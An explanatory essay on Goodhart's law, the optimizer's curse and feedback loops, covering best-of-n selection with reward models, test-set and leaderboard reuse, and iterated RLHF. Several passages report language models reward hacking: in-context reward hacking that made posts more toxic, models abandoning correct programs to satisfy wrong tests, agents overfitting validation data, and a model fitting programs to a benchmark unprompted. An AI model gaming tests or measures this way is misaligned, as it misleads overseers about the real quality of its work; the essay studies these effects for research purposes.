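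If the scores have light tails, the errors probably do too. Light-tailed errors that were independent of value should not have caused the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were related to value. They also mention other possibilities, such as OpenAI's reward models having heavier tails than the ones they tested. A sample of 16,000 texts also provides little evidence about answers that turn up once in 60,000 draws.

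Huang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because they show harm, not just a decline, and independent noise can't cause harm. The 12% loss with Mistral-7B was six standard errors below zero, so on at least some questions the reward model's errors must have been related to whether the answer was right. The reward model appears to be the same OpenAssistant model whose scores looked normally distributed to Kwa and colleagues, so light tails, at least on random strings, evidently didn't prevent the harm.

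Other reward models may have errors much more like noise. To test this, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same kind of data but reversed a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies.

They compared the results with a model in which the proxy is the gold score plus independent normal noise. In that model, a proxy's accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers in the right order, determines everything else:

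accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√α)/π

Here α is the weight from the shrinkage formula, the share of a high score that reflects true value. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to α = 0.5, as in the example with equal variances. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to α = 0.9. Two proxies with the same accuracy should therefore do equally well under best-of-n.

Wen and colleagues found that more accurate proxies tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different results. When the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, the gold score hardly fell as selection got stronger, as expected if the proxies' errors were only noise. The gold score fell noticeably with almost every proxy when the gold model was trained with 15% of the labels reversed. So a developer can't tell from accuracy alone whether a reward model's errors will behave like noise.

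If the reward model's errors are independent of the answers' value and have light tails, drawing more answers can only help. If the errors are related to value, a developer has to limit the number of answers drawn, use a more cautious selection rule or get a better reward model.

### Where feedback can still come in

Developers trained the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. That training ended before best-of-n began, so the newly drawn answers played no part in it. People mostly compared ordinary answers, which helps explain the reward model's errors. It had little chance to learn about the once-in-ten-thousand answers that strong selection finds.

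Developers may also change n after seeing the results. HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with known true values, which might come from people or a larger, more expensive model. If developers repeat this measurement from time to time and adjust n, the results of one round affect how strongly they select in the next. This feedback loop protects the goal without changing the answers or the scores.

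The decline can happen without such a loop. Huang and colleagues generated all their answers in advance, then calculated how accurate the selected answer would be if it were chosen from one, ten or thousands of them. Neither the language model nor the reward model changed between the rise in accuracy and the fall. Each point on the curve represents a single selection from a different number of answers drawn from the same source, so someone who starts with 8,192 answers gets the lower accuracy on the first try.

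Some developers use best-of-n to produce training data. They train the language model on the winning answers so that it gives similar ones without any selection. The reward model's choices then affect which answers it scores next.

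## What does a feedback loop add to one-shot selection?

Suppose someone writes 10,000 yes-or-no questions and decides the correct answer to each by tossing a coin. Whatever people score on these questions, they can't predict the answers to further questions decided the same way more than half the time. Machine-learning researchers use similar lists, with real answers, as test sets for classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories (here "yes" and "no"). They hide the answers, called labels, have a classifier predict them, and report the share it gets right.

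If labels are assigned by coin toss, every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%, so any measured accuracy above that is noise. We can therefore calculate how much more a feedback loop inflates measured accuracy than a single selection does.

### A thousand random classifiers

If 1,000 classifiers also answer by tossing coins, their scores on 10,000 labels have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the top scorer gets about 50 + 3.24 × 0.5 = 51.6%. Its true accuracy is still 50%, so the optimizer's curse produces a disappointment of 1.6 points, but there is no shortfall because all the classifiers are equally good.

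With a feedback loop, the chooser can submit one more classifier after seeing the scores. The chooser first reverses every answer of each classifier that scored below 50%, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%. The new classifier then answers each question by a majority vote of the 1,000 classifiers. After the reversals, they are right 50.4% of the time on average, so about 504 of the 1,000 votes on a question are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The right answer wins the vote about 60% of the time.

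The new classifier thus scores about 60% on the test set, and 50% on any other questions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this kind of attack on machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Its version discards the classifiers that do worse than chance instead of reversing them. In this example, that version would give about 57%. Blum and Hardt tried it on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 labels. The final submission appeared to do much better than chance on those labels, but not on 8,000 others.

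The vote does so well because it is a new option built from the scores. Someone who could only draw random classifiers and keep the best would need to draw about 10⁸⁹ of them to expect a score of 60%.

### Two rates of growth

With k random classifiers and n labels, the best score is above 50% by at most about √(log k / 2n). The vote's score is above 50% by about √(k/n) / π, as long as k is much smaller than n. With 10,000 labels, the scores are as follows:

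| Classifiers tested | Best single score | Score of the vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

A larger test set reduces both errors. With 1,000 classifiers, keeping the error to one percentage point takes about 26,000 labels if the chooser only picks the best one, and about a million if the chooser can hold a vote.

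Both rates come from the same rule. Picking the best of N options inflates the score roughly in proportion to √(log N). There are 2ᵏ ways to choose which of k classifiers to reverse, and the chooser uses the scores to find one of the best. Since log 2ᵏ is proportional to k, the error grows with √k.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use similar reasoning to work out how much a researcher can safely learn from a test set. Correcting for selection is easy if the researcher fixed the list of classifiers before seeing any scores. If later classifiers depend on earlier scores, the correction has to cover every classifier the researcher might have tried. But if everything the researcher has learned from the test set fits into b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ ways to continue, so the correction is still manageable when b is small.

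Both teams therefore propose telling researchers less. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, and otherwise repeats the old score. In a run of 1,000 random classifiers, the best score so far changes only seven or eight times on average, so the researcher gets little information for building a vote. Dwork and colleagues' method compares a result on the researcher's own data with the same result on the test set. The researcher learns only that the two agree or, if they don't, gets the test-set result with random noise added.

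### What happens to real test sets

Researchers have reused some public test sets for years, using earlier scores to choose each new model. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues published results from new test sets they had built for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of labeled pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), this was largely because the new pictures differed from the old ones. Models that did better on the old pictures mostly did better on the new ones.

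Similarly, a study of more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts competitions, compared the public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data and found little sign of serious overfitting (fitting a model to the peculiarities of particular data). Blum and Hardt looked at 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on judging photographs. The leading entries did slightly worse on the public leaderboard than on the separate data, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

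One possible reason for this, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old record are in effect using the Ladder. Another is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances to get lucky.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that good methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for the details of a test set. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, using scores on a validation set (a test set used during development). Results on separate data improved along with the validation scores throughout. In 38 of 41 cases, a fresh agent with only a 32-token description of the method and no access to the validation set did about as well as the original. The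 agents also did as well when they learned only whether each model had beaten the record.

The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximize accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on separate data.

Leaderboards that report many results may be more vulnerable than older ones that report a single score. Few submissions set a record on a single score, but with ten tasks, a submission can be the best at one task, or the best for someone who cares mostly about three of them, so the leaderboard reveals more about the hidden answers. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks by sending each question at random to one of two models, then combining the attempts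 by majority vote. When the leaderboard reported only new records in the overall score, the attacker wrongly came first in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when it reported results by task for every submission that no earlier one beat on every task. They leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

Some developers now let AI agents improve software in a loop, testing each change on the same set of tasks. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out that selection and repeated testing would let some false improvements through even if every round used new tasks. Reusing the tasks adds further error because later changes adapt to them. In an experiment of 200 rounds, with up to eight proposed changes in each, up to 20.7% of the changes that existing methods accepted were not real improvements. Sun and colleagues' method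 reports only which change it accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on. It accepted no false improvements, and its final result was within 0.04 percentage points of the best rival's.

### The best of 27 variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

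Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck was involved. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Some of that larger gap may be real, since the two versions had different strengths.

The scores of the identical copies had a margin of error of about ±20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical models would score a little over 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differed in quality, but their figures conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

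Variants of one model also resemble each other, which reduces the effect of luck. Yang and Chen calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) that 27 variants could be equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Luck matters on leaderboards even without hidden variants. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of models with adjacent ranks on another leaderboard, and in 391 the gap was too small to establish that the higher-ranked model was better.

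Publishing the best of 27 finished variants is one-shot selection, much like best-of-n. But the Arena also has a loop, because companies receive the questions that people ask their models and can use them for training. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from none to 70% increased models' win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test designed to resemble the Arena, but did little for other tasks. A company that only picks among finished variants can't make gains of this kind.

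### Options that did not exist before

A one-shot chooser can only pick from the options already on the list. If none of the twelve tins of poison contains anything dangerous to people, the clerk can't buy one that does, however misleading the trial is. In Hanoi, the bounty created new options, since nobody had farmed rats for their tails before officials offered to pay for them.

A loop can do this without anyone intending to cheat. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a language model repeatedly wrote programs and revised them based on benchmark results. It produced programs fitted to the benchmark, although nobody had prompted it to game the test.

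A loop can also change the options that nobody chooses. Suppose a secondary school admits the children with the best marks in an arithmetic and spelling exam. If it does this once, without warning, it may pick the wrong children, but the others know as much as before. If it does this every year, primary schools may give up science and music to practice for the exam, and then even a child picked at random would have a poorer education.

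In a feedback loop, independent noise still can't make a round's chosen option worse than a random pick from that round's options. But if the whole pool has got worse over earlier rounds, the winner may be worse than a random pick from the original pool.

### Errors that add up

Loops can also multiply the benefits of selection. In the model U = V + X, where value and noise each have a variance of 1, the best-scoring of ten options was worth 1.09. Suppose the chooser makes ten variations on the winner, whose true values spread around the winner's as widely as the original ten spread around their average. The chooser scores them, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats. Each round adds another 1.09, so after ten rounds and 100 scores the winner is worth about 10.9. One-shot selection from the original pool would need more than 10⁵⁰ options to match that.

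The error accumulates over rounds only if new options inherit it. If the noise is luck in each test, as with the sickly rats, the luck is new every round and the disappointment stays at 1.09. But if the noise comes from a feature of the options themselves, such as the length of an answer, each variation starts with the error of the option it came from, so the disappointment also grows by 1.09 a round and reaches 10.9.

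In this model the true value rises equally fast in both cases, because the feature that raises the score doesn't reduce it. But although a little extra length may not hurt an answer, ten rounds of selection for length could produce pages of rambling. A loop can reach such extremes with far fewer tests than one-shot selection. For example, Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to push language models much further from their starting point than best-of-n did.

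El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that loops may also make errors heavier-tailed, which would make a decline more likely. They don't prove this, but illustrate it with a simulated app that recommends content to a user. After each recommendation, the user asks for something more or less extreme. The user's taste drifts towards what the app has shown, and the test used to compare recommendation algorithms underestimates that drift. In the test, the user's original taste still makes up a third of their taste after 100 recommendations, but the actual share is less than 5%.

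El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 algorithms at random, which differed in how strongly they reacted to the user's requests. Test scores and true values had a correlation of 0.8. But the algorithm with the highest test score had a true value of only 986, while the highest true value was 56,539.

The choice among the 100,000 algorithms was one-shot. The loop ran between each algorithm and its user, and for some algorithms it turned one wrong assumption about the user into a very large error. The example is weaker as evidence that loops cause heavy tails. The satisfaction formula gives enormous rewards for recommendations that almost exactly match the user's current taste, so it could produce extreme values without a loop. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves say that the example isn't compelling evidence about practice.

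### When the feedback is wrong

In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described feedback loops that make a language model's output worse without changing its weights. In one example, a model was set to make social media posts more popular, and it used the results of its earlier posts to write new ones. The posts became more popular but also more toxic. The researchers called this "in-context reward hacking" because the model adapts to a flawed measure using only the text in its context.

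*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this in programming. A language model wrote a program, saw the result of one test the program had failed, and revised the program, up to eight times. For 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected results of two tests, so a correct program would fail both. They measured true value with hidden tests that were all correct.

All six models in the experiment got worse after their first attempt. They often abandoned a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, most often by deciding they had misunderstood the problem. GPT-5 (2025) alternately improved and got worse as right and wrong tests came up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) kept getting worse, although it had kept improving when all the tests were correct. The same feedback loop could therefore improve or worsen a program, depending on whether the tests were correct.

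Training affected how much damage the wrong tests did. Reinforcement learning on programming problems with correct tests raised the number of hacking errors by a small model, Qwen3 8B, from 229 to 855. When Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong tests to the training, the number fell to 85. Over eight revisions, the model trained with these examples increased the share of problems it solved by 2.8 percentage points despite the wrong tests, while the share fell from 47.0% to 41.4% for the model trained without the examples. But the added examples also made the model slightly worse on a separate set of problems, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to accept correct feedback.

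### Loops that repair a proxy

A second round of testing can correct errors in the first. In the model with equal variances, someone who scores 100 options once gets a winner worth 1.77. Scoring all 100 twice and averaging the results raises this to 2.05. Rescoring only the ten best gives about 2.0 and takes 10 extra tests instead of 100. This is a feedback loop because the first round determines which options go into the second. It helps because the second test has new noise. The thousand coin-tossing classifiers produced such a misleading result because the chooser reused the same 10,000 labels.

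Loops also help when they bring in new information about the goal. Bidders in repeated auctions learned to bid lower because they saw what each prize was worth. An official in Hanoi who had counted live rats in the sewers every week could have learned within weeks that the tails were misleading.

Developers of language models can do something similar with a reward model. After reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers unlike the ones people compared, and the reward model is more likely to score these new answers wrongly. In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect comparisons of the new answers, retrain the reward model and train the language model again.

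Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process on small language models. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger "gold" reward model in place of people. In each round, the gold model judged new pairs of answers to 1,000 requests. In the first round, as training moved the language model further from its starting point, its gold score eventually collapsed to below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive over the same distance, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

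Training reward models on the combined comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. Training them on only the latest comparisons, or on a sample of the same size from all rounds, gave worse results, though still much better than after a single round. Averaging several reward models also gave worse results than combining the data, but came close when the reward models were larger.

The language model's starting point mattered too. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started each round from the original language model and trained it with the improved reward model. When they continued from the latest language model instead, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model had received new data. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the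 latest model led to steady improvement on average but didn't rescue the runs that had gone most wrong.

Iterated RLHF thus contains two loops, and developers can keep one without the other. Collecting new comparisons improves the measure, while continuing from the latest language model carries its acquired faults into the next round. Restarting from the original model stops those faults from building up but also discards what the language model had learned, so Wolf and colleagues think the compromise might catch up over more rounds or with better reward models.

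## Does selection on noise make the proxy a worse measure?

A feedback loop can make a measure worse by changing the options it ranks, but one-shot selection changes neither the options nor their scores. Some researchers still count one-shot selection as a case of Goodhart's law, while others object that the measure didn't get worse. They disagree partly because the law has two common wordings and there is more than one way to judge a measure.

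### A regularity or a measure

In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that each country tended to target whichever measure of money had had the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited evidence.

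The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audits of British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more universities expect their students to get one, the less it distinguishes between students.

Dan Davies argues in *goodhart as epistemologist* that the shorter version of Goodhart's law lost an important distinction. A regularity is a relationship between two things, such as the money supply and prices, whereas a measure may be of the thing people want. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is likewise a good measure for someone trying to eliminate smallpox. Davies takes Goodhart's law as a warning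 against targeting something merely related to what you care about. Central banks now mostly target inflation itself, which causes other problems but not the one Goodhart noticed.

The wordings also differ in what makes a measure fail. Strathern's requires only that the measure become a target, which could cover the clerk in Hanoi who orders whichever poison killed the most rats. Goodhart's requires pressure for control, and he attributes the collapse to how people react to that pressure. They change their behavior to meet the target, and the authorities may overlook manipulation so they can claim success. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) also models such reactions formally. In its model, an algorithm learns from honest data, and people then pay to alter the data it receives about them.

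### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as one where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four variants, which John and colleagues later regrouped:

- Regressional Goodhart: anyone who selects by an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. The clerk tends to pick a poison that was lucky in its rats.
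- Extremal Goodhart: selection reaches extreme scores, where the usual relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to storm damage.
- Causal Goodhart: the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills in a windy area may slow the wind.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with different goals breaks the relationship, as the rat breeders did in Hanoi.

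The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse are both cases of regressional Goodhart, the variant Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest but also "the most fundamental: it cannot be avoided." They argue that any inexact measure will diverge from the goal among the highest scores. Shrinking the estimates can remove the resulting disappointment, but not the shortfall from choosing by an inexact measure. They acknowledge that their categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

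### What collapsed?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, by Grue_Slinky, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. It discusses an example from Garrabrant, in which tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the best player is only 6'3", so picking players by height alone will miss the best one.

Grue_Slinky replies that this is obvious to anyone who knows that height and ability are imperfectly correlated. Height was a decent but imperfect measure of ability before anyone used it to pick a team. It is no worse at the top of the range as long as seven-footers are still better on average than people who are 6'3". So the case doesn't fit Strathern's wording, which requires the measure to stop being good, or Goodhart's, which requires the regularity to collapse.

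Goodhart's law could be reworded to cover such cases by saying that people who optimize a goal through an imperfect proxy will often fail. Grue_Slinky prefers to count only failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable, because the name "Goodhart" suggests "unexpected things going wrong". But Grue_Slinky concedes that a definition of regressional Goodhart based on surprise could be sensible if people underestimate how much error remains even when two things are highly correlated. The optimizer's curse does seem to surprise people, such as the financial officers who blamed inflated forecasts on dishonesty or inexperience.

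Manheim replied under the post that much of his existing work "either admits your points, or addresses them". He recommended his paper with Garrabrant, which he said drew a clearer connection to the tendency for the top scorers on two correlated measures to be different people. He also agreed that the adversarial category needed more work, but he didn't say what collapses in the regressional case.

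### Correlation and slope in the top tenth

Grue_Slinky mentions that a correlation usually falls when you look only at a narrow range of scores, but doubts that Garrabrant meant this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do describe this effect. In their account, a measure becomes a target when people discard all but the top scorers. It stops being a good measure if its correlation with the goal among those top scorers falls to zero or below, which can happen even if nobody changes their behavior in response.

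The model U = V + X shows what happens to the correlation when value and noise are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1. In the whole pool, the scores have a variance of 2 and their covariance with true value is 1, so the correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71. To see what selection does to it, split the true value into two parts:

V = U/2 + (V − X)/2

The second part has a variance of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. It is uncorrelated with the score because V and X have equal variance and enter this part with opposite signs. With normal distributions, it is also independent of the score, so selecting by score changes only the first part.

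Now keep only the top tenth of scores, which are those above 1.81. They are bunched together just above the cut-off, so their variance is only 0.338. (When a standard normal distribution is cut off at t, the part above t has a variance of 1 + tλ − λ², where λ is its mean. Here t is 1.2816 and λ is 1.755, which gives 0.169, and the scores have twice the variance of a standard normal.) The rest follows from the split:

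- Variance of true value: 0.338/4 + 0.5 = 0.585
- Covariance of score and true value: 0.338/2 = 0.169
- Correlation: 0.169/√(0.338 × 0.585) = 0.38
- Slope: 0.169/0.338 = 0.5

The slope is how much the expected true value rises with each extra point of score. In the whole pool it is 1/2 as well. Gao and colleagues give a general formula for it, which is the same as the one for the shrinkage weight α. Stricter selection lowers the correlation further but never changes the slope:

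| Options kept | Correlation | Slope | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Top tenth | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.38 |
| Top millionth | 0.19 | 0.5 | 3.50 |

The score is a worse measure among the top tenth than in the whole pool in the sense that it correlates less strongly with true value, but the slope of true value on score is the same in both groups.

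### Which standard to use

The correlation falls because the remaining options have similar scores, not because the score has become a worse measure. Keeping the middle tenth of the options instead would lower the correlation to 0.07, even though average options aren't under selection pressure. If one option scores a point higher than another, it is better 69% of the time, whether both are near the top or near the bottom. In the whole pool, the higher-scoring option is better in 75% of random pairs. In the top tenth, this falls to a little over 60% because most pairs there are less than a point apart.

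People who overlook this can abandon a good measure. Suppose the correlation between entrance exam marks and degree results would be 0.71 if a university admitted every applicant. The university admits only the top tenth by exam mark, finds a correlation of 0.38 among them, and may wrongly conclude that the exam is nearly useless. Yet the students it admitted did much better than students picked at random would have done.

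El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the normal case only a very weak Goodhart's law because the correlation falls so slowly. If the standard deviation of the noise were a tenth of that of the true value, their rough rule implies that the correlation would stay high until selection kept only about two options in 10²². Majka and El-Mhamdi later called the correlation "only a first check" and recommended looking at how the goal itself changes. In the table, the goal rises from each row to the next.

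The correlation still matters to someone who has to tell the remaining options apart. Strathern made this kind of complaint about degrees, since an employer can't use degree class to choose between applicants who all have the same one. In the model, the score explains half of the variance in true value in the whole pool but only about 14% in the top tenth. If the university gave its new students a second, equally noisy exam and ranked them by total marks, their ranking would depend mostly on the second exam.

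*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* counts a disappointing result as a Goodhart failure only if knowing about it would have led people to act differently. When all scores are equally noisy, someone who learns that winners are worth half their scores will still choose the top-scoring option, so by this standard nothing failed. But the farmer who planted a wheat variety because of one lucky plot would have chosen the other variety, and the oil company that bid its full estimate would have bid less. Regressional Goodhart can therefore count as a failure when knowing about it changes which option to choose or how much to pay.

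With heavy-tailed noise, the slope can also change and even turn negative among the highest scores, so the measure is worse there. But it was just as bad at those scores before anyone used it for selection.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimization. In selection, someone can try any option, gets feedback on how good it is, and cares only about the final choice. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are. Demski's most basic example is a filter that accepts some options and rejects the rest in a single pass, as in the clerk's trial of twelve poisons.

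A controller, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path through the world. The missile has to steer as it flies, and each turn affects which turns are possible later. It can't fly ten routes and keep the best. Officials in Hanoi were also exercising control when they paid for rat tails, because each week's payments changed conditions in the city before the next week's.

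A selector's success is easier to judge than a controller's, because we can compare the selector's choice with an option picked at random, as in the definition of harm used here. Judging a controller requires imagining what would have happened without it. For example, nobody knows how many rats Hanoi would have had without the bounty.

Manheim and Garrabrant's variants fit this distinction fairly well. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can occur through selection alone. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, so it belongs mainly to control. For example, the reading on a thermostat above a radiator may match the room's temperature while the heating is off. Once the heating comes on, the air around the thermostat warms first, so the heating switches off while the room is still cold.

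Adversarial Goodhart can occur in one round of selection or over many. The rat breeders responded to a bounty that was already running, but an agent who knows in advance how someone will select can prepare for it. A poison maker who had heard about the clerk's trial could have sent an unusually strong tin. That would take only one round, but it would no longer be selection on noise, because the maker would have chosen the tin to suit the test.

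Demski says the distinction between selection and control isn't precise and that many systems do both. A chess program compares thousands of moves before playing one, but it can't take that move back. The clerk also goes from selection to control when the poison reaches the sewers, where the surviving rats may learn to avoid it. If the clerk had run the trial in the sewers instead of in cages, the rats might have learned to avoid the poison during the trial.

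Goodhart's central banks also combined selection with control. Each selected the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with incomes, then tried to control it. Some of that stability was probably luck, so the relationship would probably have deteriorated more than those of the other measures even if nobody had reacted to the target. But luck alone would leave the chosen measures, on average, at least as stable as the rejected ones. If they ended up less stable, that would point to the changes in behavior that Goodhart describes.

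## Does one-shot selection refute the feedback condition or redefine it?

If proxy failure requires feedback, it shouldn't affect a clerk who tests twelve poisons once and orders the one that killed the most rats. The argument that this clerk is a counterexample has four steps:

1. When someone picks the highest of several noisy scores, the chosen option is worth less on average than its score, so the proxy has diverged from the goal.
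2. A single choice of this kind contains no loop. The options, their scores and the way of scoring are the same after the choice as before it.
3. So a proxy can diverge from its goal without feedback.
4. So feedback isn't necessary for proxy failure.

Smith and Winkler proved step 1 for unbiased scores, but the other steps can be challenged. A critic could reject step 2 by arguing that the choice changes the world once the clerk acts on it. Step 3 assumes that only a loop counts as feedback, and step 4 assumes that any divergence counts as proxy failure. All three objections appear in the article by John and colleagues or in the debate that followed it.

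### Counting the choice as feedback

John and colleagues say that feedback can raise a proxy "via incentivization, reinforcement, selection, or some other means". By this definition, the clerk gives feedback and step 3 is false.

They defend this broad usage with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's idea of "selection by consequences". A pigeon that gets grain for pecking a button pecks it more often, and a gene that helps its carriers reproduce becomes more common. In both cases, the consequences of an action or trait determine how common it becomes. The clerk's choice similarly takes the winning poison from one tin in twelve to the whole of next year's supply, but winning doesn't make any tin better at killing caged rats.

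In one of the commentaries, Jonathan Bartlett objects that selection is only "an eliminative force". Bartlett argues that it can remove bad proxies or reward existing good ones, but can't create any.

If every choice by score counts as feedback, the feedback condition may require only that someone uses the proxy to choose. One of the article's examples, the Virginia opossum, helps to test this. Mothers sometimes bear more young than they can feed, and in 1920 a researcher named Hartman described 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues treat the mother as the regulator, the newborns as the agents and speed as a proxy for their quality. Newborn marsupials have exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak newborn that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier rival to a teat.

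Each newborn races once, and winning doesn't make its forearms any stronger. Whether the races change later generations depends on inheritance. Animal breeders use a simple equation for this:

R = h² × S

Here S is how far the selected parents exceed the average, h² is the heritability of the trait (roughly, the share of its variation that parents pass on), and R is the change in the next generation. If the winners' forearms are 10% stronger than average and h² is 0.3, the next generation's forearms will be about 3% stronger. If forearm strength depends only on where a newborn lay in the womb, h² is zero and forearms will be no stronger after a thousand generations. Mothers would still lose some healthy young to weaker rivals in every litter, but these losses would not increase over the generations.

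Mothers select by speed whether or not forearm strength is heritable, but this selection can make speed a worse proxy only if forearm strength is heritable. John and colleagues also describe an arms race over a hormone. Early in pregnancy, mothers used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, and mothers came to require more of the mimic. Embryos now make "heroic" amounts, in a form that lasts longer in the blood. Such a "proxy treadmill" takes many generations, because a single generation of mothers could misjudge its embryos but couldn't drive up the amount of hormone that embryos make.

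The broad sense of feedback also raises a problem for the claim that feedback is sufficient. According to John and colleagues, a proxy is under pressure to become a worse approximation of the goal whenever the feedback and complexity conditions both hold. Noise can meet the complexity condition. Sickly rats, a cold cage, a heaped spoonful or a miscount can each raise a tin's score without making the poison better. In their second appendix, John and colleagues themselves match the causes of noise to the causes in their framework that affect proxy and goal unequally.

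If the clerk's choice counts as feedback, the trial meets both conditions, and the count of dead rats should be under pressure to become a worse measure. There is no such pressure in the model with normal noise, where an extra point of score predicts the same extra value among the top scorers as anywhere else, however many options the chooser compares. When a proxy holds up in other systems, defenders of the conditions can say that something is counteracting the pressure. They can't say that here, because nothing in the model responds to the choice.

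If feedback means a loop, the shelf of poisons has no bearing on whether feedback is sufficient. Counting the clerk's choice as feedback preserves the claim that feedback is necessary, but it makes the shelf a counterexample to the claim that feedback is sufficient, the one John and colleagues state outright.

They have two possible replies. They can say that "a worse approximation" only means that the winner's score is further above its true value than a typical score is. The claim would then be true but add nothing to Smith and Winkler's theorem. Or they can insist on the rest of the feedback condition, which says that the proxy must rise through the agents' behavior or through evolution. Tins of poison neither behave nor evolve, so the clerk's choice no longer meets the condition, and step 3 stands.

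### Does acting on a mistake create a loop?

John and colleagues discuss the optimizer's curse in their second appendix, which divides Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law into two pairs. They call the causal and adversarial variants control problems, because using the proxy changes the world. They call the regressional and extremal variants "inferential", because the chooser takes the options and scores as given. In an inferential problem, making the measure a target only moves the search to a part of the data "where the approximation becomes worse or breaks down".

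The appendix says that the highest scores tend to exceed the regression line, which leaves the goal short of what the proxy suggests. That doesn't quite fit the optimizer's curse with normal noise, because the line that predicts true value from score passes through the average true value at every score, including the highest. The top options fall below the line where true value equals score. Someone who uses shrinkage predicts from the regression line, and so won't be disappointed on average.

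John and colleagues consider pure inference problems of minor interest, but argue that the failure becomes "overtly causal" when someone acts on the result. In their example, a robot acts on a faulty inference and thereby "causes the measure to become a worse measure". They conclude that all four variants fit their general mechanism.

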